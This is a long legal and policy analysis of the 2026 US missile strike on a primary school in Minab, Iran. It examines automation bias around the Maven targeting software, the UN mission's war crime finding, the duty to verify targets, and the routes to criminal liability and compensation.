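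A few years ago, Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI tool. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were more likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

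The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they were not using a language model inside a military targeting system, so the results cannot show how often an officer at CENTCOM would miss an outdated entry. But they are a reason to be careful about short training courses, since one that taught officers just enough to feel comfortable with Maven might leave them in the group most likely to trust it too much.

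Human analysts make mistakes without AI too, and software might catch some of them. Retired General Joseph Votel, a former CENTCOM commander, told Task & Purpose that he favoured using AI in target selection because it can examine huge amounts of data much faster than people can. The former member of the civilian protection centre who wrote for Just Security also proposed chatbots that combine current data on civilians with good practice, to counter bias in targeting. The centre could have hosted experiments with such tools, but the department was cutting it.

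The case for using AI to protect civilians therefore rests more on good reasons than on measured results. A program that compares every target with last week's images would very likely find errors that a rushed analyst would miss. To show that the program reduced civilian harm, the Pentagon would need to compare strikes or exercises with and without it, and count its false alarms as well as the mistakes it caught.

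### When approval is a judgement

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was very probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing whose witnesses are listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, invited speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

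Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. Maven formally only supports it, but if officers approve whatever the software presents, its ranking determines what gets hit. Whether a person's presence could have changed the result is therefore a better test of human control than who gives the final order.

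For that to be possible, the person needs to see more than the recommendation. The officer approving the compound would have to know the date of the entry, which agencies had confirmed it, and whether any evidence contradicted it. The officer would also need enough time to ask for a new image and the freedom to reject the target without damaging their career. Twenty-nine minutes might be enough for an isolated radar station that staff vetted last week but far too little for a walled compound in a town.

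Common Dreams reported that after the school strike in Minab, lawmakers asked Hegseth whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target and at what point people review AI output. The timing matters because if the software chooses which evidence to show before the review, the reviewer may be checking the software's summary rather than the building itself.

How often reviewers reject a target is ambiguous evidence of whether they are exercising judgement. A low rate could mean that they approve everything, or that earlier checks had already removed the bad candidates. The Pentagon could find out which by running an exercise at wartime speed, planting outdated entries among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stopped. Their approval would count as judgement if they caught nearly all of them. If they missed most, CENTCOM would need to slow down or add reviewers before it relied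 on their approval again.

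## The Minab school strike as a test of the rules

On the first morning of the war, CENTCOM's reviewers faced something close to that exercise, but with a real error. One entry in their target data was at least ten years out of date. It listed a building in Minab, a small city near the Strait of Hormuz, as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. By then the building was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. American missiles hit it during morning lessons.

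### From naval base to school

The label had once been correct. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that the building stood inside the Guard's compound until sometime between 2013 and 2016. Then a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down and the building got three entrances for the public. Someone marked out a sports pitch on the tarmac outside and painted the walls blue and pink. The Guard's navy kept using other buildings on the block, so the school stood beside a lawful target, but satellite images that anyone could obtain showed the difference. The school had also been easy to find on the internet for years.

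The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied CENTCOM with the description, kept the old label. An analyst reportedly recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. CENTCOM officers later used the agency's entry to produce coordinates for a strike, reportedly without checking it against recent images or intelligence.

The United States already had the information, because one of its own analysts had recorded it in the 2019 note, almost seven years before the strike. A current photograph of the block would have shown CENTCOM's officers the same thing, so it would not help CENTCOM much to argue that the note was not reasonably available to them because they had no way of searching it.

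### The missiles

US officials said the American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school came under attack an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Just Security gives a wider window, from about 10.00 to 10.45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

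Three missiles struck the school. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room, and the third probably landed close by.

The evidence points to Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and munitions experts found that fragments in photographs matched the missile. No other country in the conflict is known to have Tomahawks. The video shows only the base, so it would be weak evidence alone. However, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the school.

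The missile apparently hit what it was aimed at. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* (2026) notes reports that the attackers selected and then struck 13 structures in Minab. If the school was one of the 13, the missile's accuracy made things worse, because it accurately hit a building that had been misidentified.

The time between the missile strikes is still unexplained. Just Security describes three hits "in rapid succession", yet the principal had time to move the children and make calls. If the navy launched all three missiles together on fixed settings, nobody may have had a realistic chance to stop the later ones. If somebody could see the first impact and redirect or withhold the others, the duty to call off an attack once its target proves to be civilian becomes relevant. The Pentagon has not published the launch times, which would do much to settle the question.

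### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, partly because people are counting different groups.

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* puts the death toll at 156. UN investigators found that at least 156 people were killed, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) gives a reported figure of more than 120 children. Just Security counts at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives "more than 165 people".

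Higher figures come from both Iranian and international sources. In a letter to the US government on 20 July, published by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2026), six UN human rights experts cited at least 168 deaths, almost all of women and girls. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 168 pupils alone, plus several teachers and other staff. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, told the UN Human Rights Council that the attack killed at least 175 people, mainly girls. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, gives the same minimum.

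The best-supported minimum death toll is 156, because two bodies that investigated the strike settled on it, though they may have relied on some of the same local records. The two accounts that give 168 disagree about who that number covers, so at least one is wrong. The legal argument would be the same for 120 deaths as for 175.

### What reporters learned about AI

The original mistake was a human one, because the building had become a school by 2016, before Maven or Claude existed. The remaining dispute is over whether software carried that error into the strike, or failed to catch it when people were relying on the software to do so.

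In March, Semafor reported that humans were to blame. Just Security wrote that the inquiry was considering human failure, an AI-assisted mapping system or a mixture of the two, and that officials thought the AI explanation unlikely. But the independent investigation, which interviewed service members involved in the strike, began only that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The early sources may well have been describing where the wrong label came from, which is much easier to establish than why nobody noticed it.

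CNN reported in July that the military had bypassed warnings that the intelligence needed re-vetting. The Jerusalem Post, relaying CNN, said the military had delayed an intelligence review linked to the strike. If that is right, somebody had recognised that the data might be bad, and CENTCOM's problem went beyond an old entry looking like a new one.

In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had cited overreliance on AI, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag the stale data. This claim is more specific than most of the speculation about AI and Minab. It could be true even if the software did not invent a target or recommend the school. Staff only had to check less carefully because they believed Maven would warn them about old entries.

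Just Security described a similar danger in March. A tool that took in the agency's old codes without checking their age would not have created the error, but might have "laundered it into the strike package" by making it look like fresh analysis.

### Do the CNN and Bloomberg accounts conflict?

The CNN and Bloomberg reports probably don't conflict. CNN reported that people bypassed warnings, and Bloomberg reported that staff wrongly assumed they had a safeguard. Both could have happened in a headquarters preparing for a thousand targets in a day. An analyst could have warned that a batch of entries needed another look, while an officer at a different desk, who had never seen the warning, trusted Maven to mark the bad ones.

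Each account makes the other slightly more plausible, because people are more likely to skip a slow manual review if they think the software does the same job.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts would conflict if they described the same people. An officer who had read that this intelligence needed re-vetting could hardly claim to have relied innocently on the lack of a warning from Maven. The names and times in the Pentagon's file would show whether that happened. Until the department releases them, nobody outside it can say which failure came first or which mattered more. Bloomberg's report is later, but that alone is no reason to prefer it to CNN's.

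Semafor's version is right in a narrow sense, since relying too much on a tool is a human error. But "humans to blame" omits what those humans thought the tool was doing for them, which is the most useful part of the story. Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions omits the same thing. Humans very likely did decide to strike the building in Minab, and some of them may have done so assuming that a computer had already checked it.

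### Palantir's software and Claude

Palantir changed Maven after the strike, but this is weak evidence about what went wrong, because companies improve products after accidents whether or not the product was at fault. American courts generally refuse to accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

Better evidence would come from the version of Maven that CENTCOM was running on 28 February. Investigators would want to know whether it displayed an entry's age, whether it could access the system that held the 2019 note, and what Palantir, in its manuals, and the military's trainers had told users to expect. If Maven had never offered a warning about stale data, the fault would lie mainly in training and staff assumptions. If it had a warning that failed, the product would be at fault, and if somebody had switched the warning off, the command would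 be responsible.

No public evidence ties Claude to the error. Amnesty International notes that CENTCOM has confirmed using AI tools in the campaign, but that confirmation was about the campaign as a whole, not this building. Bloomberg's report of misplaced trust was about Maven, and Just Security names Maven, not Claude, in discussing how software might have passed on the old label.

Claude could have played a part in the strike. An officer might have asked it to summarise the file on the Minab base, and a fluent summary could have left out the date of the entry, but there is no evidence that anyone made such a request. If the Pentagon kept a record of what users typed about that block, it would show whether Claude handled the file. If Claude did not, the strike is evidence about databases, Maven and the people using them, and should not be cited as a failure of language models.

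### The UN mission's finding

The most serious official finding so far came from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate Tehran's repression of protests. The mission's report of 17 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61) also covered two American strikes on the first day of the war.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had struck the school and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Lotz quotes the mission as reasoning that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify that the building was a military objective. Gabor Rona, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, summarises the conclusion as a reckless failure to verify the target.

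"Reasonable grounds" is a standard for investigators, well below the proof a criminal court needs, and the mission cannot convict anybody. It asked for information and a meeting with US officials but got no reply, so its finding about what happened inside CENTCOM rests on outside evidence.

The mission is hard to dismiss as friendly to Tehran, because in the same report it accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, against its own people. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, found that part convincing.

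The other American strike in the report hit a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. YAC News reports that a missile scattered tungsten pellets over the complex and nearby homes and that 22 people died. CENTCOM denies carrying out the strike. Lotz reports that the mission called both strikes indiscriminate, while Rona calls Lamerd disproportionate because the weapon chosen spreads fragments over a wide area. The two descriptions are compatible, because Additional Protocol I treats a disproportionate attack as one kind of indiscriminate attack. Minab is a harder and less familiar kind of case than Lamerd, because the weapon there hit one building and the objection is to the choice of that building.

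### How a strike on one building can be indiscriminate

In law, an accurate strike can be indiscriminate, just as shelling a whole town can. Protocol I defines indiscriminate attacks to include those "not directed at a specific military objective", and a missile can land within a metre of its aim point without being directed at one. The missiles in Minab seem to have gone where the navy sent them, but that does not rule out an indiscriminate attack under this definition.

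Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) describes this category slightly differently, as attacks not directed at a "known" military objective. The word "known" helps explain the mission's argument. A soldier who fires a carefully aimed shot through a closed door, without knowing whether a fighter or a family is behind it, has not distinguished between the two. On the mission's view, CENTCOM similarly aimed at a building without finding out what it was.

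A defender of the strike has two good replies. First, the database described the building as military, so CENTCOM officers directed the missile at what they mistakenly took to be a specific military objective. Second, the protocol adds that indiscriminate attacks are "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction", and a single guided missile does not obviously fit those words.

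The answer to both questions depends on how well founded the officers' belief was. Officers who rely on images from the previous week are distinguishing between military and civilian buildings, even if they turn out to be mistaken. They are barely doing so if they rely on a label that is at least a decade old and that nobody has compared with the building. If CENTCOM was prepared to fire at every structure that carried the code, even if the structure's use had since changed, its method would have hit barracks and schools alike. In that sense the attack was of a nature to strike both without distinction, although each missile had a single target.

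The analysis also depends on whether the assault on all 13 structures counts as one attack. If it does, one could argue that the attack was directed at a naval base, which was a lawful target, and that hitting the school was a terrible mistake within it. That would make the charge of indiscriminate attack harder to sustain, but it would not make the strike lawful, because the duty to verify applies to each objective. Treating the assault as one attack is also strained, since the planners apparently picked structures individually and the mission concluded that a missile was aimed at the school.

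The mission's label is therefore defensible, but it is too broad on its own. Every strike on a wrongly identified building follows some failure to find out what the building was. If all such failures made an attack indiscriminate in the criminal sense, an honest officer who missed one check would be a war criminal. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* states the accepted position that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. A further element has to separate the criminal cases from the rest, and the mission used recklessness.

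### Careless or reckless?

A careless officer doesn't notice a risk, while a reckless one notices it and goes ahead anyway. Whether an officer noticed the risk is very hard to establish from outside a headquarters.

Courts have not agreed that recklessness is enough for a war crime conviction. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sets a higher standard. It generally requires intent and knowledge, and it has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Protocol I treats such an attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The United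 States has joined neither treaty.

This explains much of the disagreement about Minab. In March Just Security applied the Rome Statute's test and concluded that an error caused by an outdated database fell "well short" of it, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. In April Kumar argued that the strike may still have been criminal if it resulted from recklessness. The Asser Institute went further and argued that the failure was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

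The Asser argument is incomplete. A photograph showed the school's new use, but an officer who never opened it would not have seen that. That officer may have been grossly negligent without being aware of any particular danger. The institute is right that gross negligence is evidence of recklessness, and a court could infer awareness from it, but the court would still have to find that a particular person was aware.

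In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. They had reportedly relied on an outdated map, according to Just Security. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against investigating the bombing and thought it inappropriate to blame senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. CENTCOM's commanders could cite this precedent to argue that they should not be blamed for wrong information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

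CNN's report is what would distinguish Minab from Belgrade. A commander who had been told that the intelligence needed re-vetting, and who struck anyway, would look a good deal more like someone who accepted a risk. Bloomberg's report points the other way for anyone who sincerely thought that Maven screened out old entries. The two news accounts, which fit together well enough as a story of how the strike happened, therefore lead to different legal results for different people:

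| What the person approving the strike knew or did | Duty to verify | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the building was a working school | Broken | Yes, a deliberate attack on civilians |
| Knew that the intelligence needed re-vetting and went ahead | Almost certainly broken | Arguably, if recklessness is enough |
| Assumed without checking that Maven would flag old data | Probably broken | Probably not, unless the person had reason to doubt Maven |
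| Studied a recent image and misread it | Probably met | No |

Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the attackers deliberately targeted civilian sites, including the school, which would put the strike in the top row. No public evidence supports that claim, and the UN mission found a different crime. Based on what is known, the strike realistically belongs in the second or third row.

Rona's article includes the criticism that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case". This is fair, at least on the question of recklessness. The building's history and the fact of the strike were enough to show that the United States failed to verify the building. But the mission needed evidence of what somebody realised beforehand to show that the failure was reckless, and the people who could have supplied it would not answer the mission's letters.

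Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum, both professors of international law, published two papers on the strike in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum 2026) examines whether the available evidence shows a violation. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum 2026) addresses American accountability. The two questions need separate treatment because a state can break the law through the combined failures of many people, none of whom had a guilty mind. The old label, the unconnected note and the missing image check were failures by different offices, but all are attributable to the United States.

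*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. That was a good reason to withhold judgment in the first week of March, but it is a weaker one now. The target was a fixed building, its change of use was visible to anyone, and the Pentagon's own preliminary finding blamed old data. The American rule that protects reasonable, good-faith mistakes offers little defense, because it is hard to see how failing to check the building was reasonable. The breach of the duty to verify is about as clear as it can be without the targeting file, though a war crime remains possible but unproved.

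### The American response and the missing report

President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In May Admiral Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". According to Lotz, the US government had still not formally claimed responsibility by 17 September, and neither the White House nor the Pentagon immediately responded to the UN findings.

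Trump's defence that "mistakes are made" would, if true, rebut only the most serious charge, that the strike was a deliberate attack on children. The mission accused the United States of not doing enough to find out what it was hitting, and on that point his remark is closer to an admission.

Congress has been asking for the investigation's findings for months. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report (ABC News). Lawmakers demanded publication again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

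In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) described it as all but finished for months. A few days later, according to a transcript posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. He replied that the investigation was still going on and "when it's time to release it, we will". The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because a nearly finished inquiry can still be formally open. But if the election was the reason for the delay, that reason no longer applied after 3 November, and no public version had appeared by early December.

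The delay has practical as well as political consequences. CENTCOM resumed fighting in July, and Maven spread to more of the military over the summer. If investigators had concluded that staff expected a warning the software did not give, every officer using Maven needed to know at once. The Pentagon may have told them privately, but allies, Congress and the public have no way to know whether it did.

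### Which rule would have stopped the strike?

Several safeguards in the Joint Chiefs' procedures could have failed in Minab even if everyone had followed them. The no-strike list could have inherited the same wrong label, and Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the agency's outdated data would not have exposed the error. An authorised officer's approval does not correct a false description either.

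The limit on the age of intelligence would have had a better chance. Any limit shorter than ten years should have taken the building off the list until somebody checked it again, if the folder recorded when an analyst last examined the site. If it recorded only the file's last edit, a spelling correction could have made a decade-old judgement look new.

The rules on images were even stronger. Under the five-year rule for target images, a building that became a school by 2016 should have come up for a routine check at least once before February 2026. The Guard's base was a lawful target on the same block, so anyone estimating the danger to civilians from striking it should also have had an image of the school less than six months old. CENTCOM may have been working under later versions of these rules, but it is very unlikely that a revision dropped the requirement to check images.

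All of these are ways to meet the same legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. Verification was feasible for a fixed building in the opening strikes of a war that the United States began. If CENTCOM had met that duty, it would have taken the school off the target list, whether a person, a computer or both had put it there.

The rules about AI would have done little to prevent the Minab school strike. A Tomahawk fired at a location that people chose is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, which Directive 3000.09 allows. The White House framework then in force restricted the use of untested AI to detect civilians before an attack, but there is no public sign that anyone used AI for that purpose at the school. The Pentagon's principle of traceability is the most relevant, but it would have helped only an officer who had already decided to check.

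Bloomberg's account suggests one modest but useful AI rule: whoever fields a tool like Maven should have to tell its users in writing which checks it does not perform. Staff who knew that Maven would not warn them about old entries would have had less excuse to wait for a warning. They would still have had to look at the picture, and any recent picture of that block showed a playground.

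## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful strike

Failing to look at that picture very probably broke the duty to verify a target, but getting a court to punish someone for it or order compensation is much harder. A criminal conviction requires proof that a particular person had a guilty state of mind. In July, however, an unnamed official said in a report carried by the Californian television station KEYT that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps. Iranian families also have almost nowhere to bring a claim against the United States itself.

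### Courts-martial

American service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which has no list of war crimes, so military prosecutors charge ordinary offences instead. Kumar explains that a soldier who kills a prisoner faces the same murder charge as one who kills a spouse at home. Brian Cox, a retired judge advocate who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, has said that murder and manslaughter are a poor fit for targeting decisions.

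Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Code, fits better, and Just Security considered it the most realistic charge over Minab. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that the accused meant to hit a civilian building. An officer who was responsible for checking an image's date and failed to do so could be guilty even if the software had displayed a high-confidence label.

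It would be hard to prove whose job the check was. The case would be fairly simple if a written procedure assigned it to a named post. If staff at each desk had reason to think that another desk, or Maven, did the checking, the defence has a good argument that the accused was not responsible for it. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, and many Defense Intelligence Agency analysts are civilians. Military law also generally allows five years to bring such a charge, so it is probably too late to prosecute anyone for failing in 2019 to carry the school's new use over to the targeting database.

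Negligent homicide carries up to three years' confinement, compared with 18 months for neglect of duty that leads to a death. It requires only simple negligence, meaning less care than a reasonable person would have taken. But prosecutors must also show that the defendant's negligence caused the deaths and that the killing was unlawful, and the defendant would argue that a good-faith mistake about a target is part of lawful combat. A 2002 case suggests how such a prosecution might end. An American pilot near Kandahar bombed Canadian soldiers he had mistaken for attackers, killing four. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped that charge and found him guilty of dereliction at a disciplinary hearing. It reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

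Commanders decide whether a dereliction case goes to trial, and they usually start from an administrative inquiry. CENTCOM ordered one for Minab, led by a general from outside the command. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that the investigating officer collects statements and records and recommends what to do, but must refer any sign of a crime to criminal investigators immediately. The article draws on a study of more than 200 CENTCOM inquiries into civilian harm, which found that the military rarely sought out survivors or visited the site. An unnamed official told NPR, in remarks Kumar quotes, that the Minab inquiry would establish "how this mistake happened", whereas a criminal investigator would first ask whether it was a mistake.

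### The War Crimes Act

Federal prosecutors can charge civilian officials as well as troops under the War Crimes Act. It criminalises murder and intentionally causing serious injury, among other acts, but Just Security notes that it excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. Much of that wording concerns civil wars. For wars between states, the Act refers to the Geneva Conventions and the 1907 Hague Regulations, whose drafters did not have in mind accurate missile strikes on the wrong building.

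Politics is a bigger obstacle to prosecution under the War Crimes Act than the Act's wording. The Justice Department brought its first case under the Act only in 2023, against four Russia-affiliated soldiers accused of torturing an American in Ukraine. The Act lets the secretaries of defense and state give their views on a possible prosecution, so Hegseth would have a say in a case about his own department's strike. A president can also pardon the accused, whether the case is in civilian or military court. In 2019, Trump pardoned two army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one convicted of murder and the other awaiting trial on a murder charge.

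### When the machine was wrong

An officer who orders a strike on a school because a screen labels it "naval headquarters" intends to destroy the building but not to attack a school. Under American military law, an honest mistake of fact is usually a defence to a charge that requires intention or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. For a charge of negligence, the mistake must also have been reasonable. An officer who unreasonably trusted the label may therefore have a defence to a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, but not to one of negligent dereliction of duty.

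Software makes an honest mistake easier to prove, because the label on the screen is evidence of what the officer thought, but it can also help prove recklessness. If testers had told a command that a tool mislabels one in five buildings in towns, an officer who fired at ten of its suggestions without checking them would run a nearly 90% risk that at least one was wrong, assuming the errors were independent. If the officer also had hours to spare and a drone overhead, it would be hard to call that anything but reckless. The case for recklessness would be much weaker if the officer had good reason to believe the error rate was one in 10,000. Dismissing an alert, or knowing that somebody had switched the alerts off, would also count against the officer, which is why the reported warnings before the Minab strike could matter so much.

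Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends partly on who is judging. The ICRC's study of customary law counts reckless acts as "wilful", and Kumar cites the jurist Antonio Cassese, who wrote in 1999 that a person who takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians can be guilty. The American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. A foreign court could therefore treat a strike as a war crime even if a court-martial considered it poor judgement. Kumar argues that the narrower American reading would not protect anyone from international criminal responsibility.

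*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the UN mission's finding of a war crime at Minab, even though it considers the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says American forces have undoubtedly committed war crimes in the conflict. Showing that individuals are responsible for the strike is harder than showing that the strike was unlawful.

### Commanders and the International Criminal Court

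Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates if the superior knew, or in some versions should have known, and failed to prevent or punish them. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis in 1945. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre, the judge applied a stricter test, telling the jury that it had to find that Medina actually knew of the crimes.

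Just Security doubted that anyone could be held liable for Minab under command responsibility, because a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute reserves the conscious-disregard test for civilian superiors, such as a defense secretary, while a military commander can be liable if he "should have known" of the violation. An admiral is therefore somewhat more exposed to liability than the article suggests.

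The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the analysts and planners made an honest mistake, there was no crime for their commander to prevent or punish. A commander who personally approved the target would be directly responsible for that decision and judged on his own state of mind. If an inquiry showed that a subordinate had recklessly ignored a warning, a superior who read the findings and did nothing could become liable at that point. According to KEYT, CENTCOM has had the independent findings since April.

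The International Criminal Court cannot currently hear the case. It normally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member's nationals, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The UN Security Council could refer the war to the court, but Washington has a veto. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration without joining, but Tehran has a strong reason not to, because the prosecutor could then also examine the crimes against humanity that the UN mission attributed to Iran's government. Other countries can try some war crimes wherever they happened, but they would need to obtain a suspect and evidence held in American files.

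### What the United States owes

Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations. It cannot blame a supplier's software, since its own officers chose to rely on the output. Kumar says the state owes full reparation, which includes compensation, rehabilitation and, where appropriate, prosecuting crimes.

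No court can easily make the United States pay compensation for an unlawful strike. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. Iran has sued there before under aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States, but the United States ended the friendship treaty in 2019, and the aviation treaties don't cover a strike on a school. Iranian courts have ordered the United States to pay billions of dollars in other cases, and it has not paid.

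American law offers families even less. The Foreign Claims Act, under which the military pays for harm like road accidents abroad, excludes combat. The Pentagon may still make ex gratia payments, which don't admit fault. Just Security notes that Pentagon policy also allows other amends, including acknowledgement, medical care and repairs to buildings. Families have no right to any of this. When Congress set up the current payment scheme in 2019, it capped payments at $3 million a year worldwide. Spending a full year's budget on Minab would provide about $19,000 for each of the 156 dead on the lowest credible count.

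### Iran Air Flight 655

The closest precedent for suing over an error involving an automated combat system also comes from the Persian Gulf. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship had Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles at them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

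Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. They lost in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Nejad v. United States*, a separate suit against the government and 12 contractors, a federal trial judge had already dismissed such claims as a political question that courts should leave alone. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with that reasoning and held that judges can hear claims for damages over military operations, even from enemy civilians, citing a 1900 case in which the Supreme Court made the Navy return two Spanish fishing boats.

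The relatives then ran into sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many kinds of negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but excluded claims arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court held that a deliberate decision by the executive to fight another country's forces on a significant scale was enough to create a "time of war". The present war easily meets that test, whether or not Trump had the authority to start it.

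The judges thought Congress had three reasons for the exception. It did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. It also saw little sense in compensating the victims of negligence when forces at war deliberately harm so many others. The third reason was that few Americans would want to punish their own forces for injuring the other side. On this reasoning, the exception applies to careful and careless strikes alike, regardless of "whether the target we choose performs the function we believe it does". A suit against the government over Minab would almost certainly fail because of that language.

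The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court extended the exception to them. The court reasoned that one purpose of the exception was to ensure that nobody owes a duty of care in combat to the people under fire, and that letting relatives sue the makers of Aegis would create that duty indirectly. The judges also relied on the facts that the airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not told the ship that it was civilian. None of these facts has an equivalent for a primary school, which has a fixed location and cannot answer radio calls.

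The court ended the case before a trial could establish whether Aegis was defective. The system seems to have had some of the crucial facts right. AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals* notes that Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, although the crew misidentified its flight profile. Immunity blocked compensation and also meant that no court examined how the display, the crew's expectations and the stress of the gunfight combined to produce the error.

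The families eventually got money through diplomacy. Iran took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, where the United States argued that it had immediately announced it would compensate the families. The two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians who died, or about $249,000 a person. One of the Ninth Circuit judges noted that Washington had deliberately not acknowledged any wrongdoing in making the earlier payments. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) adds that some of the crew later received medals and that the United States has never formally apologised.

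### Contractors after Hencely

For years other courts ruled along similar lines to *Koohi*. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, blocked claims against contractors over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the appeals court for Virginia and the Carolinas adopted a similar rule in 2014. This "battlefield preemption" protected contractors working under military command in a war zone from most negligence suits. They could still face claims of deliberate wrongdoing. In 2024 a Virginia jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay three former Abu Ghraib detainees $42 million, and the company appealed.

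The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three on 22 April, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), that a military contractor is protected from a suit over its wartime conduct only if the government ordered or authorised that conduct. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the issue as whether wartime interests block a suit even over conduct that breached the contract and violated military orders. The majority held that they do not, rejecting the doctrine known as battlefield preemption. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan, had employed a man who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he made a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed mainly Fluor's lax supervision.

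Justice Thomas's opinion contrasts two older examples. The maker of a military helicopter could not be liable for an escape hatch that opened outwards if the government had specified that design. But if the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling power, the manufacturer still has to include the safety features that state law requires. Manufacturers of stock products generally have to include them too.

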